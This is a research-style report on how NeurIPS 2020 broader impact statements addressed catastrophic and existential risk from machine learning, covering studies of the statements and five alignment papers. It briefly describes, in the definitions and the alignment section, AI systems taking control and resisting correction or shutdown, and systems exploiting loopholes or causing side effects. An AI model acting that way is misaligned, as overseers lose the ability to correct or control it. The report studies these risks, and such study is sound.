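# Catastrophic and long-term risk in NeurIPS broader impact statements

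## What NeurIPS asked of authors in 2020

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a yearly research conference on machine learning and computational neuroscience, and one of the largest in artificial intelligence. In 2020 its organisers required every paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the ethical aspects of the work and its future societal consequences, good and bad. In 2021 they replaced it with a checklist of questions on research practice, which is still in use. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), for example, includes the checklist's question on broader impacts.

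The statements from that single year form a larger record than any other conference had produced. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects the statements of all 1,898 accepted papers in a public dataset, so anyone can look up which harms research teams named when a conference told them to name some. This report covers the largest of those harms, for which there are three terms.

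*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of sudden or lasting harm to very large numbers of people, such as many thousands of deaths after an automated controller brings down a continent's power grid in midwinter. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for example through AI systems that take control of human affairs and can't then be corrected or switched off. *Misuse at scale* is deliberate harmful use of a technology that could affect whole populations. Using forged video to swing a national election would count, but using it to blackmail one person would not. The categories overlap, since deliberately releasing an engineered pathogen would be misuse at scale and would cause a catastrophe. But a power grid can fail without anyone intending harm, and a disinformation campaign can reach millions of people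 without killing anyone.

### How a paper gets into NeurIPS

Machine learning research is usually published in peer-reviewed conference papers rather than in journals. In 2020 authors uploaded an anonymous paper of at most eight pages by 5 June. Area chairs, each responsible for about 20 submissions, first picked out papers that were very likely to fail, and more senior chairs checked those picks. Reviewers each had four to six papers, which they reviewed in July and scored from 1 to 10. Authors then had a week to write a one-page reply. According to NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), the senior area chairs and the four programme chairs, who ran the whole process, made the final decisions in September after a round of discussion. Successful authors submitted a final, "camera-ready" version in October.

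Published counts of the submissions differ. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, give over 9,000, citing a post that the programme chairs wrote during reviewing. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, give over 11,000 without citing a source. The lower figure is safer because it comes from the organisers. One guess is that the higher figure includes abstracts, which authors had to register nine days before the paper deadline, and some of these presumably never became papers. On the lower figure, about one submission in five was accepted.

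The broader impact requirement reached much of the field. Researchers could ignore the ethics workshops NeurIPS had run before, but the new requirement, as Abuhamad and Rheault point out, applied to every submission. The conference took papers in ten subject areas, from optimisation theory to robotics and AI safety. Ashurst and colleagues found that 13% of the accepted papers had at least one author from Google, and that about a third combined university and company affiliations. The organisers also expected all authors to be available as reviewers, so many of the people who wrote statements would be judging other people's. The requirement did not cover work that companies chose not to publish.

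### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using peer review in this way was two years old. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) first appeared as a blog post in March 2018, written by members of a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. It argued that computer scientists routinely advertise the social benefits of their work and leave out the harms, as if medical researchers described what a treatment cures but never its side effects. It proposed that reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative".

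As a first threshold for "reasonable", Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should address a negative impact if it was relevant to their paper and had already received significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply and lenient on authors, but it favours harms that have already happened or at least made the news. The proposal opens with a list of such harms: lost privacy, very low pay in crowdwork, automation that disrupts the careers of hundreds of millions of people, and generated audio and video that might threaten democracy. Some of these are very large, but a harm without precedent would pass the test only if journalists had already connected it with the sort of research in question.

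Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. They replied that researchers routinely make such forecasts when they promise benefits, so discussing harms only makes explicit an uncertainty that already exists. They also thought a good share of uses were predictable enough. For example, anyone could have seen years in advance that self-driving vehicles might disrupt the job market. They expected some boilerplate too, but preferred it to no discussion of impacts.

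The proposal recommended that conferences should still publish a paper that would probably do more harm than good, but that the research community should count a pattern of such projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion. It was stricter about grant proposals, because taxpayers have no reason to fund work that hurts them. So even in its original form, the scheme required disclosure but could not stop a dangerous paper from being published.

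### The wording authors saw

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required a statement of the work's "potential broader impact", "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and told authors to take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The requirement was meant "to provide a balanced perspective", which is close to what Hecht and colleagues had wanted. Within days, Ofer (2020) noted in a LessWrong post, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, that none of this had appeared in earlier calls. Many LessWrong readers worry about existential risk from AI. One commenter warned that, without guidance, people would "think of wildly different things". Another hoped that the rule would eventually make safety work more acceptable in the field, even if some authors only wrote filler.

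In a blog post about the new rules, quoted by Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers said more precisely that researchers should consider the beneficial applications of their work "but also potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". This is the closest the organisers came, in any of the official wording, to asking researchers to think about misuse.

It did not carry over into the document that authors had open while they wrote. In the paper template, NeurIPS (2020) offered four prompts, as examples:

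- who may benefit from the research
- who may be put at a disadvantage by it
- what follows if the system fails
- whether the method exploits biases in the data

The prompts kept the blog post's reference to failure but dropped its reference to nefarious use. An author could still raise misuse under the second prompt, but NeurIPS did not ask there who might want to do harm with the result, or how many people an accident could affect. NeurIPS (2020) left the same gap in its list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), which offered one model sentence each on positive impact, negative consequences and failure of the system. The call, the template and the FAQ contain neither "catastrophic" nor "existential", and they do not indicate how severe or how remote a harm had to be to deserve a mention.

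The broader impact statement went at the end of the paper, before the references, and did not count towards the eight-page limit, so lack of space was not a reason to write little. This placement also separated the statement from the part of the paper that reviewers scored on technical merit.

The template also let authors write that the section was not applicable to them. According to the FAQ, they could do this if their work was "very theoretical" or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The FAQ also gave theorists a sentence to copy: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." A statement that says no more than this is an opt-out. The exemption for general work is odd, because a method with no particular application in view may end up with many.

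### Could a statement sink a paper?

In February 2020 the conference's communications chair, Michael Littman, told VentureBeat that reviewers would assess only technical contributions, and that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to protect authors' anonymity (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*, 2020). The plan had evidently changed by the time authors submitted. The organisers told them in the FAQ to include the section for review, and reviewers had to report whether it was adequate.

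According to the same FAQ, no paper would be rejected solely on the basis of its statement. Yet under the call, the chairs could reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". These rules are compatible if the statement is treated separately from the research it describes, and the review form roughly did that. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers used question 11 to assess whether the authors had adequately addressed their broader impact. In question 12, they indicated whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns, and they were to keep their score independent of the answer. Papers flagged in question 12 could go to specialist ethics reviewers, who assessed 13 papers.

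Hullman (2020), a computer scientist who does not publish at NeurIPS, argued in the post *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* that a frank statement could still lead to a paper's rejection, even if the statement was not the formal reason. If the statement points out a danger that a reviewer would have missed, the reviewer can flag the paper, and the ethics reviewers can turn against it. An author who knows of a danger that reviewers are likely to miss is therefore slightly safer not mentioning it. Hullman's argument is about what the rules rewarded, and the post offers no evidence that anyone acted on this incentive. The incentive is especially strong for unfamiliar harms, since reviewers are least likely to think of those on their own.

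The ethical grounds for rejection were narrow. The call gave as examples methods, applications or data that "create or reinforce unfair bias" or have "a primary purpose of harm or injury". A reviewer could read these examples broadly, but neither describes a method built for an innocent purpose that someone else might later use to hurt large numbers of people.

The chairs enforced the broader impact requirement lightly at first. In an account Hullman quotes, they say that about 9% of submissions had no impact section and that they rejected none of them for it. They required the section only in the final version of accepted papers.

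### Review boards and funders

Scientists in other fields had faced similar requirements before. An institutional review board is a committee, usually at a university, that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Some computing conferences check the ethics of papers that involve users or their data. Public funders such as the US National Science Foundation ask applicants to describe the wider impact of a project. Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS rule with all of these. They use "narrow" for impacts that come from the research process itself, such as an injury to a volunteer, while "broad" impacts include downstream consequences, which result from later use of the research.

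| Mechanism | Research covered | Impacts | Good or bad | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS requirement | All except very theoretical work | Broad | Both | Late |
| Review boards | Human subjects | Narrow | Both | Early |
| Computing conferences' own checks | Varies | Narrow | Both | Late |
| Funders' impact sections | All | Broad | Mainly good | Early |

Catastrophic harm from a machine learning paper would nearly always be a downstream consequence. Review boards focus on research volunteers and don't look for it, and a funder that asks about public benefit gives applicants little reason to mention it. The NeurIPS rule was the only one of the four that asked about broad impacts and pressed authors to include harmful ones. It also came late, since the experiments were over by June 2020. An author who discovered a serious danger while writing the statement could withdraw the paper or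 add a warning, but could no longer choose a different project.

An earlier trial was similar to the NeurIPS design. A British research council required nanoscientists applying for a grant to submit a register of risks, and explicitly asked for environmental, health and societal impacts. Prunkl and colleagues report that very few applicants addressed environmental impacts and none addressed future societal impacts. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they had lacked guidance on how to assess impacts and felt the task was beyond their expertise, while those who had engaged more with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This was a single study in another field, but it gives a reason not to read too much into silence about large harms, since scientists may leave them out because they do not know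 how to write about them.

### The unofficial guide

NeurIPS wrote little guidance of its own. In the FAQ, the organisers referred authors to the 2018 proposal, a newer post by Hecht, a published paper with a 191-word statement as an example, and a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then based in Oxford. Abuhamad and Rheault attribute that guide to a group of researchers, not to the conference, and suggest that later guidelines could draw on it.

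The guide's seven authors included Jan Leike and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked on long-term risk from AI, Leike on the technical problem of keeping advanced systems aligned with human intentions and Dafoe on governance. Prunkl and colleagues, who include five of the guide's authors, list both men at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre best known for its research on existential risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, helped organise the conference's workshop *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2020) that December. People who took catastrophic risk seriously were therefore close to the experiment from the start. They reached authors through a link in the FAQ and a workshop held after the papers were finished, whereas everyone who submitted had the template's four prompts in front of them.

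## Which benefits and harms the 2020 statements named

Authors writing a broader impact statement in 2020 had four prompts, an exemption for theoretical work and no length limit. Two teams have studied what they wrote. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 statements closely and sorted the contents into themes. (Hullman is the computer scientist who argued that a frank statement could get a paper rejected.) Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements, measured their length and counted their words.

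One team read 300 statements closely, which captures what each author meant but covers only 16% of the total. The other team counted words across all the statements, but word counts don't show whether an author who mentioned "privacy" saw a threat to it or promised to protect it. The two teams still arrived at similar lists. Authors wrote a great deal about how well their methods perform, and the social concerns they raised most were bias and privacy.

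### The common themes

Nanayakkara and colleagues used thematic analysis, which groups coded passages of text into themes. The first author went through the statements in random order, pulling out quotations, grouping similar ones and revising the groups as new material came in. The co-authors checked the interpretation. The team stopped at 300 statements because, according to their poster about the study, they had "reached saturation", meaning that further statements no longer changed the themes.

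Some themes concern how authors described consequences, such as how specific or certain they were, and others concern what authors recommended for avoiding harm. The table covers the areas where authors expected an impact.

| Area of impact | Kind | Statements (of 300) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Technical | 90 | 30% |
| Bias | Societal | 72 | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | Technical | 64 | 21.3% |
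| Privacy | Societal | 58 | 19.3% |
| Generalisability | Technical | 46 | 15.3% |
| Accuracy | Technical | 38 | 12.7% |
| Interpretability | Technical | 31 | 10.3% |
| Environment | Societal | 30 | 10% |
| Labour | Societal | 19 | 6.3% |
| Media and misinformation | Societal | 18 | 6% |
| Democratisation | Societal | 17 | 5.7% |

Generalisability means that a method also works on data or tasks unlike those it was trained on. Interpretability means that people can understand how a system reaches its outputs. Democratisation means wider access to tools or skills, such as software that lets untrained people edit photographs like professionals. The split between technical and societal themes is rough, since "bias" can mean a skewed estimate or unfair treatment.

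The shares add up to more than 100% because one statement could touch on several themes. On average, a statement touched on 1.6 of the eleven themes, and 56% of the mentions were of technical themes. Bias and privacy were the most common societal themes, but at least 170 of the 300 statements mentioned neither.

The shares also combine benefits and harms within each topic. An author who promises to save electricity and one who worries about the carbon footprint of training large models both count toward the 10% for the environment, so that figure isn't the share of authors who feared environmental damage.

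Because the order was random, the 300 statements should roughly resemble the full set. The true share is probably between about 20% and 28% for bias, and between about 4% and 9% for labour. The sample therefore can't reliably rank the last three themes, but the gap between efficiency and labour is real.

### Technical gains in place of social ones

Efficiency is an odd benefit to find at the top of a list of broader impacts, because a faster algorithm does not in itself affect society. Its first effect is to reduce the electricity needed for training, which lowers emissions if people don't respond by training more or larger models. It also lets smaller laboratories use the method, which benefits society if they use it well. Authors can support the first effect with experiments they have already run, but the later effects depend on economics and on other people's decisions, which machine learning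 researchers have no special training in predicting. An author who stops after the first effect has written something true and easy to defend. This also answers the template's question about who may benefit, provided that other researchers count as beneficiaries.

*AI Broader Impact Statements*, a web page where Stanford's human-computer interaction group demonstrates a text-analysis tool, reproduces ten of the statements. One, about a method for training optimisers, says that the method could cut the "time, energy and expense" of building models and that it "seems to pose no substantial societal risk". Another, about labelling medical scans, is roughly twice the average length. It says that an expert needs up to two hours to label one patient's scans and that software could save much of this time. It doesn't discuss what happens to a patient if the software outlines a lesion wrongly, although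 the template included a question about failure.

The drawback named in the statement for a quantum computing paper is that existing quantum devices can't yet run its algorithm. This is a technical limitation given in place of a social harm, just as a technical gain is given elsewhere in place of a social benefit. Only three of the ten statements name a way the work itself could hurt people. Ten examples from a demonstration page can't support an estimate, but they help show what the shares in the table consist of.

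Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, noticed the same habit before the conference. They examined 35 accepted papers already online as preprints and listed "confusing technical advances with positive impact" among the concerning trends. Some authors assumed that any adoption of their method would be a benefit. Others never asked whether the score they had improved measured anything people care about, or used the statement to promote their work. Authors working on defences against adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to fool a model, might present their work as inherently good and skip its limitations.

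This is not always evasion, because a theorist may have no more direct effect on society to report than a model's reliability, which is a matter of life and death when the model steers a car. One of the ten statements on the Stanford page comes from a paper on why a common training technique works. According to the statement, wrong predictions in healthcare and autonomous driving "can lead to catastrophic consequences", and a better understanding of the technique would make such systems more dependable. This is a reasonable case for the research, but it presents the severe harm as a problem the paper helps to solve, not one to which it might contribute.

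Technical themes such as robustness also make it easy to overlook the size of a harm. Discussing job losses at any length requires some idea of how many people might lose their jobs. But an author can write that a method is more robust without deciding how many people a failure would affect, or whether it would spoil a photograph or cause a citywide blackout.

### Word counts for all 1,898 statements

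Ashurst and colleagues extracted the impact section from every paper in the proceedings and ranked the words, leaving out common ones such as "the". The top five were "learning", "work", "data", "models" and "applications", which could have come from any other part of the papers. The team therefore drew up a second list, of the 30 most frequent words that they judged to be related to societal impacts. The entries that point to a particular kind of concern are these:

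| Concern | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Privacy | "privacy" 403 |
| Fairness | "biases" 334, "bias" 307, "fairness" 243 |
| Robustness | "robust" 309, "adversarial" 296, "robustness" 260 |
| Safety | "safety" 202 |

The most common word for a field of application was "medical", with 238 occurrences, followed by "robots" and "science", with 123 each. The main themes were much the same for university and company authors, and across regions.

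These figures are counts of word occurrences, not of statements. If privacy came up in 19.3% of all statements, as it did in the sample of 300, then about 366 statements mentioned it, yet the word was used only 403 times in total. Some statements may have raised privacy in other words, for instance by discussing surveillance, but the most likely explanation for the low count is that many gave it only a single phrase.

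Several of the words also have technical meanings. "Bias" is a property of statistical estimators, and "adversarial" is part of the name of a popular type of image generator. So the counts confirm that fairness and robustness were familiar topics, but they don't reliably show how many authors worried about either.

### Length and authorship

The average statement had 169 words in about seven sentences, close to the length of the example NeurIPS had linked to. The median was 138 words. The shortest statements consisted only of the words "Not applicable".

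The longest statement, at 4,337 words, is in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It covers misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and the paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. Ashurst and colleagues point out that some of the paper's authors had contributed mainly the analysis of ethical questions, and that the paper credits individuals for work on fairness and on threats. The statement shows how much a team could write if it put specialists on the task. It also distorts the statistics, because it contains about one in every 74 words in the whole collection. Statements in natural language processing papers averaged 340 words with it and 223 without it.

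The length of the statements varied with the subject. Those in theory and optimisation papers averaged just under 120 words, and those in papers on applications and on the social aspects of machine learning slightly over 200. Statements in health papers reached 265. Those in computer vision papers averaged only 166, although the field's methods are used in surveillance and in forging images, both already in the news in 2020. Length is a weak measure of thought, however, as the long statement on medical scans shows, and a short statement may name a serious danger in one sentence.

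The authors were also concentrated in a few regions and institutions. Two-thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution, while only ten had one in South America and three had one in Africa. Over 28% of the papers had an author from Google, Stanford, Microsoft, MIT or Berkeley. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that this concentration influenced how authors saw the impact of their work, and that any institutional bias at the most prolific places would have a large effect. But they also found that themes hardly varied by region or type of employer, which is some evidence against their suspicion unless the whole field shares the same bias.

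Impact statements in papers written entirely in the United States averaged 182 words, compared with 135 for papers written entirely in China. Attitudes to ethics, company policy, or the effort of writing in English as a second language might explain the difference, but the data can't separate these explanations.

### More benefits than harms

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in the statements to test whether authors discussed positive and negative outcomes equally. They took the synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and ignored negated uses. The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. At least one positive word appeared in 90% of statements, and at least one negative word in 80%. Statements also used synonyms of "strength" about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation" (1.3 and 0.6 per statement).

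Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy. In their example, an author writes that a method could be applied in healthcare. The author clearly means this as a benefit but uses no synonym of "positive", so the count misses it. The count can also miss harms, since an author can predict mass unemployment without using any word that means "negative".

The word counts also seem too high to reflect only named benefits and harms. Together, the two lists account for 8.2 words in an average statement of 169, or about one word in 21. Across the whole collection, the positive list alone must have produced some 8,700 hits, more than three times as many as "learning", the most common word. The lists must have caught many ordinary words, most of which probably did not describe consequences for society. "Positive" and "negative" are also standard technical terms, as in "false positive". A statement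 that only repeats the conference's instruction to consider positive and negative outcomes adds one hit to each list without naming a benefit or harm.

The ratio of 4.6 to 3.6 therefore means little by itself. Its direction is probably right, because the close reading supports it. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors left out negative consequences, some said there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. Boyarskaya and colleagues found authors who conceded a risk and then dismissed it. One team wrote that the good from basic research on public datasets "far outweighs" any downstream risks. Another acknowledged that its method might fail and confuse engineers, but was certain that this would have no ethical or societal consequences.

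Ashurst and colleagues suggest that part of the imbalance between benefits and harms may have arisen because authors assumed that NeurIPS, like many funders, was mainly interested in benefits.

### Harm to whom?

Boyarskaya and colleagues were most concerned about the people authors overlooked. In some of the 35 preprints, "benefits" meant benefits to companies or governments, and "harms" meant obstacles to deploying the technology. Authors described systems as "reliable" or "secure" without specifying for whom. They attributed bad intentions to users but never to developers.

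On the same list, Boyarskaya and colleagues object that some authors thought of harm only in connection with war, government or "mass disaster". They quote a sentence saying that the work is academic and "does not pose foreseeable risks regarding defense, security, and other sensitive fields", and cite three papers for it. A few authors thus seem to have considered large-scale harm, but treated it as the definition of harm and stopped once they found that their own paper did not meet it. Anyone who counts mentions of large-scale harm has to watch for sentences like this one, in which authors mention such harm only to dismiss it.

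Boyarskaya and colleagues wanted authors to pay more attention to individuals and vulnerable groups, not to larger disasters. They use the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's phrase "failure of imagination" for a picture of the future that leaves out what actually happens. One of their examples is software that rates the sentiment of a text, which developers first built to assess product reviews and others later used to predict whether a person intended suicide. A researcher who considered only shoppers would have missed the people for whom an error matters most. The same reasoning applies to harms on a larger scale, although Boyarskaya and colleagues don't extend it that far.

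They also saw good practice. Some authors admitted they could not tell what their theoretical work would lead to. Others considered whether a safety measure might itself do harm. One team named people paid to label data on crowdwork sites as a group that could lose out.

The study covers only 35 papers, less than 2% of those accepted, all by authors who had posted a preprint before a workshop deadline. Some of these authors may have rewritten their statements for the final version. Boyarskaya and colleagues give examples that help readers recognise each trend, but they don't report how often it occurred.

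### A language model sorts the statements

In *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) later ran the statements through LLooM, the tool on the Stanford page. LLooM uses a language model to do some of a human coder's work. The model first condenses each text into a few bullet points. A clustering algorithm then groups similar points from different texts. For each group, the model generates a concept and a yes-or-no question that defines it, such as whether a text discusses the risk of job displacement. Finally, the model scores every text against each question.

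LLooM produced 14 concepts for the NeurIPS statements. Several were technical, such as "Generalization Improvement" and "Efficient ML Algorithms". Others were closer to social concerns, such as "Privacy Concerns" and "Energy Conservation". About 9% of the statements fitted none of the concepts.

Lam and colleagues compared this with BERTopic, an older kind of program that groups texts by similarity and labels the groups with keywords. BERTopic found only two topics. One was a catch-all containing 93.3% of the statements, and the other had the keywords "societal", "consequences" and "foreseeable". These are also the main words of the opt-out sentence that NeurIPS had supplied, so the second topic probably consists largely of statements that copied it.

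Stanford HCI's demonstration page shows a different set of four concepts: bias and fairness, security and attacks, environmental impact, and job displacement. Users can enter a "seed" term to steer the model towards a subject. The four concepts match four of the themes that Nanayakkara and colleagues had found by hand (bias, robustness, environment and labour). The match is weak confirmation, because the tool analysed the same body of statements and a person had chosen the direction of the search.

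LLooM also made many mistakes. Lam and colleagues had a person check four of its concepts against the statements, and on average only 61% of the model's matches were correct. Its F1 score, which combines this figure with the share of true matches found, was 0.55, so it must have missed roughly half of the true matches. The model was GPT-3.5, and a current, much stronger model would presumably do better. Some disagreement would remain, because people disagree too. On a set of political posts, two human annotators agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the model. The theme shares are also open to disagreement, because they depend on how one small team defined the themes.

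### Concerns too rare to register

All of these methods favour what is common. Suppose that exactly ten of the 1,898 statements had raised some unusual danger. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is about

$$\left(1-\frac{300}{1898}\right)^{10} \approx 0.18,$$

or nearly one in five. If the sample did include some, it would most likely be one or two, and a careful reader might well file them under a broader heading such as safety. Saturation is no protection against this. It means that the themes had stopped changing, and one odd statement in 300 gives little reason to change them.

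The published list of 30 societal words leaves out less frequent ones. The last word on it, "safety", occurred 202 times, so a word used once in each of 150 statements would be missing, even though it appeared in 8% of all statements. LLooM analyzed a sample of at most 200 statements and could return at most 20 concepts. Lam and colleagues warn that a larger sample might have yielded different concepts.

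To find a rare harm, a researcher has to look for it deliberately, for instance by searching the public dataset for particular words. LLooM also lets users write their own criterion, such as whether an author mentions large-scale deaths, and apply it to every statement. A complete run of the tool cost Lam and colleagues $1.44 on average. Reviewing the results would take more work, since someone would have to check each match by hand and then sample the statements that the model had not flagged.

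## How often catastrophic or long-term harm appears

No published study seems to have counted how many of the 1,898 statements mention catastrophic or existential risk, so any estimate has to be inferred from studies with other aims. Nanayakkara and colleagues report no theme for either. Ashurst and colleagues list only the most frequent words, though they suggest that the statements can help reveal which issues researchers neglect, and they invite others to analyse the dataset further.

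Catastrophic harm probably appears in no more than about 3% of the statements. Explicit references to mass death or human extinction are probably rarer still, though the evidence can't show that there were none.

### What a sample of 300 can rule out

Suppose that Nanayakkara and colleagues met no mention of catastrophic risk in their 300 statements. If a share $p$ of all statements contained one, the chance of drawing 300 at random and finding none would be about $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5% when

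$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

which is about 1%, or 19 of the 1,898 statements. If the true number were higher, an empty sample would be less than a one-in-twenty accident. The exact bound is slightly tighter, at about 17 statements, because the team read nearly a sixth of a finite collection and never drew the same statement twice.

Nanayakkara and colleagues did not report that catastrophic or long-term harm was absent from the statements they read. They reported themes, counted only some of them, and could easily have included a danger mentioned two or three times under a broader theme.

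Something similar happened a year later in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, for which Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) coded 231 statements from the 2021 conference. The earlier study's three authors all took part. The paper mentions in passing that some researchers said their work could help develop biochemical weapons. It groups this risk with forged videos and intrusive surveillance under a theme on adversarial users, which covers 33 statements. The published figures don't show how many of those concern weapons. Liu and colleagues note that the misuses in this group differ widely in severity, but the list of themes alone doesn't show that they include a weapon capable of mass killing.

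If the 2020 sample contained five cases that the coders filed under other themes, the same kind of calculation gives an upper bound of 3.5%, or about 66 statements. Coders sorting consequences into themes would probably have remarked on many more cases than five, so 66 is a reasonable ceiling, although it is based on a guess about the coders and not on a count.

The upper limit applies to mentions of harm on the scale of mass casualties. Large-scale misuse probably came up more often, since some of the statements on media and misinformation presumably concerned effects on whole electorates.

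### Searching for "catastrophic" and "safety"

The word counts give a much weaker bound. "Catastrophic" could have occurred up to 202 times, as often as "safety", without making the list of societal terms that Ashurst and colleagues compiled. If each occurrence came from a different statement, almost 11% of statements would contain the word. Their shorter list, of settings where people might apply the research, ends with "industry", at 73. A word like "military" therefore probably occurred no more than 73 times, but that limit doesn't apply to "catastrophic", which isn't a setting.

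A direct search for "catastrophic" would avoid this limit, but machine learning researchers use the word for fairly ordinary harms. One of the statements that Stanford HCI reproduces includes a warning of "catastrophic consequences" in healthcare and driving. It comes from a paper on self-distillation, in which researchers train a neural network on the predictions of an earlier version of itself. Nothing suggests that the warning refers to anything larger than a wrong diagnosis or a car crash, which can kill people but not thousands at once.

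They use other strong words in the same way. They write that it can be "dangerous" to apply methods without understanding them well. They hope their technique will allow "safer" applications, meaning models that generalise better and whose stated confidence better matches how often they are right. The risk they name in their own work is unwanted bias, which might cause fairness and privacy problems. A search for "catastrophic", "dangerous" or "safer" would flag this statement as a warning of grave danger, although a person reading it for harms would file it under bias.

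"Safety" has several more meanings. Another statement on the same page, from a paper on sequential decisions in settings such as road traffic and financial markets, includes a call for measures to ensure "the safety of the system at any point in time". This could mean preventing collisions in traffic, but it must mean something else in a market. "Safe exploration" is an established term for research on avoiding harmful actions while a system is still learning. "Catastrophic" is also part of a technical term, "catastrophic forgetting", which refers to a network losing an old skill as it learns a new one and does not by itself harm anyone.

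The dataset itself also has errors. According to the documentation of *RAFT* (2021), a text classification benchmark that reuses the statements, software downloaded the papers and extracted the text, and people have not reviewed all of it. Some statements may be cut short or otherwise wrong. A truncated statement might lack its only sentence about catastrophic or long-term harm. An extraction that ran too long could include the list of references, where some papers on AI safety cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about existential risk from AI. A search for "superintelligence" would then find a paper whose actual statement never raised the subject.

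These problems affect automatic searches more than human readers. The statements total about 321,000 words, which one person could read in roughly 21 hours. Two people with an agreed definition of catastrophic risk could determine the number in a week, checking any doubtful text against the original paper. The question is open only because nobody seems to have done this and published the result.

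### When the consequences would arrive

On long-term consequences, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that only 31 of their 300 statements (10.3%) gave any timeframe for the effects they described. Allowing for sampling error, the share among all statements is probably between 7% and 14%. Even the authors who gave a timeframe rarely did more than distinguish "immediate" from "long-term" effects.

NeurIPS did not set a time horizon for the statements, and some authors chose a very short one. Ashurst and colleagues found statements that covered only immediate impacts, and cite one that covered the next six months. An author looking only that far ahead could honestly report no catastrophic risk from nearly any paper, even one introducing a method that a dangerous system will later depend on.

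The number of authors who mentioned catastrophe could still exceed the timeframe figure, since someone can warn of human extinction without giving a date, and a disaster such as a failed power grid needn't be far off. A long horizon also doesn't imply severe harm, since an author might write that a method will save hospitals money in the long term. Searching for "future" would not help either. The word occurs 398 times, but researchers routinely end a paper by suggesting "future work", and anyone who repeated the conference's instruction used it too.

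### What alignment researchers wrote

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Many alignment researchers worry that a very capable system with the wrong goals could do enormous damage, so their papers are the most likely to discuss catastrophic risk. Five alignment papers from the 2020 conference are therefore informative, although they were hand-picked and can't support an estimate for the whole field.

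In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained a language model using people's judgements of which summaries were better. The technique is useful well beyond summaries because it lets people train a system on a goal they can recognise but can't write as a formula.

Two of the papers deal with side effects, the damage a system does while pursuing its goal because its instructions don't rule it out. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards a program for keeping other tasks possible. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, the shortest path to the goal led through a vase, and the program learned to go around it when given the extra reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), by a different team, tests a related penalty in a larger and more complicated game world. With the default settings, the program caused just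 over half as many side effects as an ordinary one and still earned 98% of the reward.

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020) presents a set of tests for programs that learn by copying people. A simulated robot learns a task from demonstrations, such as pushing a block into a corner, and then has to repeat it with blocks of a different colour, shape or position, which the programs often failed to do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), a 2020 conference paper with a later preprint date, is a mathematical study of what happens when people give a machine an incomplete description of what they want.

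The table shows how strongly the authors put things in the preprints, whose wording may differ slightly from the proceedings.

| Paper | On more capable AI | Harms and problems named |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Safe behaviour harder to ensure; "the consequences will be more severe" | Clickbait, manipulation, toxic or biased text, large-scale unemployment |
| *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* | Exploitation of loopholes "likely to get worse" | Energy use, "unexpected issues" |
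| *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* | Nothing specific | "Catastrophic impact", cutting corners on safety |
| *Consequences of Misaligned AI* | Consequences of badly specified goals "increase as well" | Clickbait, misinformation |
| *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* | Nothing specific | Job loss, identity theft, copying of robot software, wrongly learnt goals |

Only one of the five statements contains the word "catastrophic", and none contains "existential" or "extinction".

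The exception, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, is about 90 words long. Its authors ask developers to consider how reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, "might produce policies with catastrophic impact". (A policy is the program's rule for choosing actions.) They add that developers should not rely blindly on a penalty for side effects, even a well-tested one. They don't say how large a catastrophe they mean. The sentence before the quoted one is about robots, so they could mean an accident in a single factory. But the paper cites *Superintelligence* and acknowledges a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's future, so they very likely knew that "catastrophic" could also be read as referring to such threats.

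They also describe how a known danger could go unaddressed. The penalty may make a system worse at its main task, which would give developers who want to beat their competitors a reason to "cut corners" on safety. This argument applies at any scale, from a faulty warehouse robot to companies racing to build the most powerful AI, and the authors again don't specify which scale they mean.

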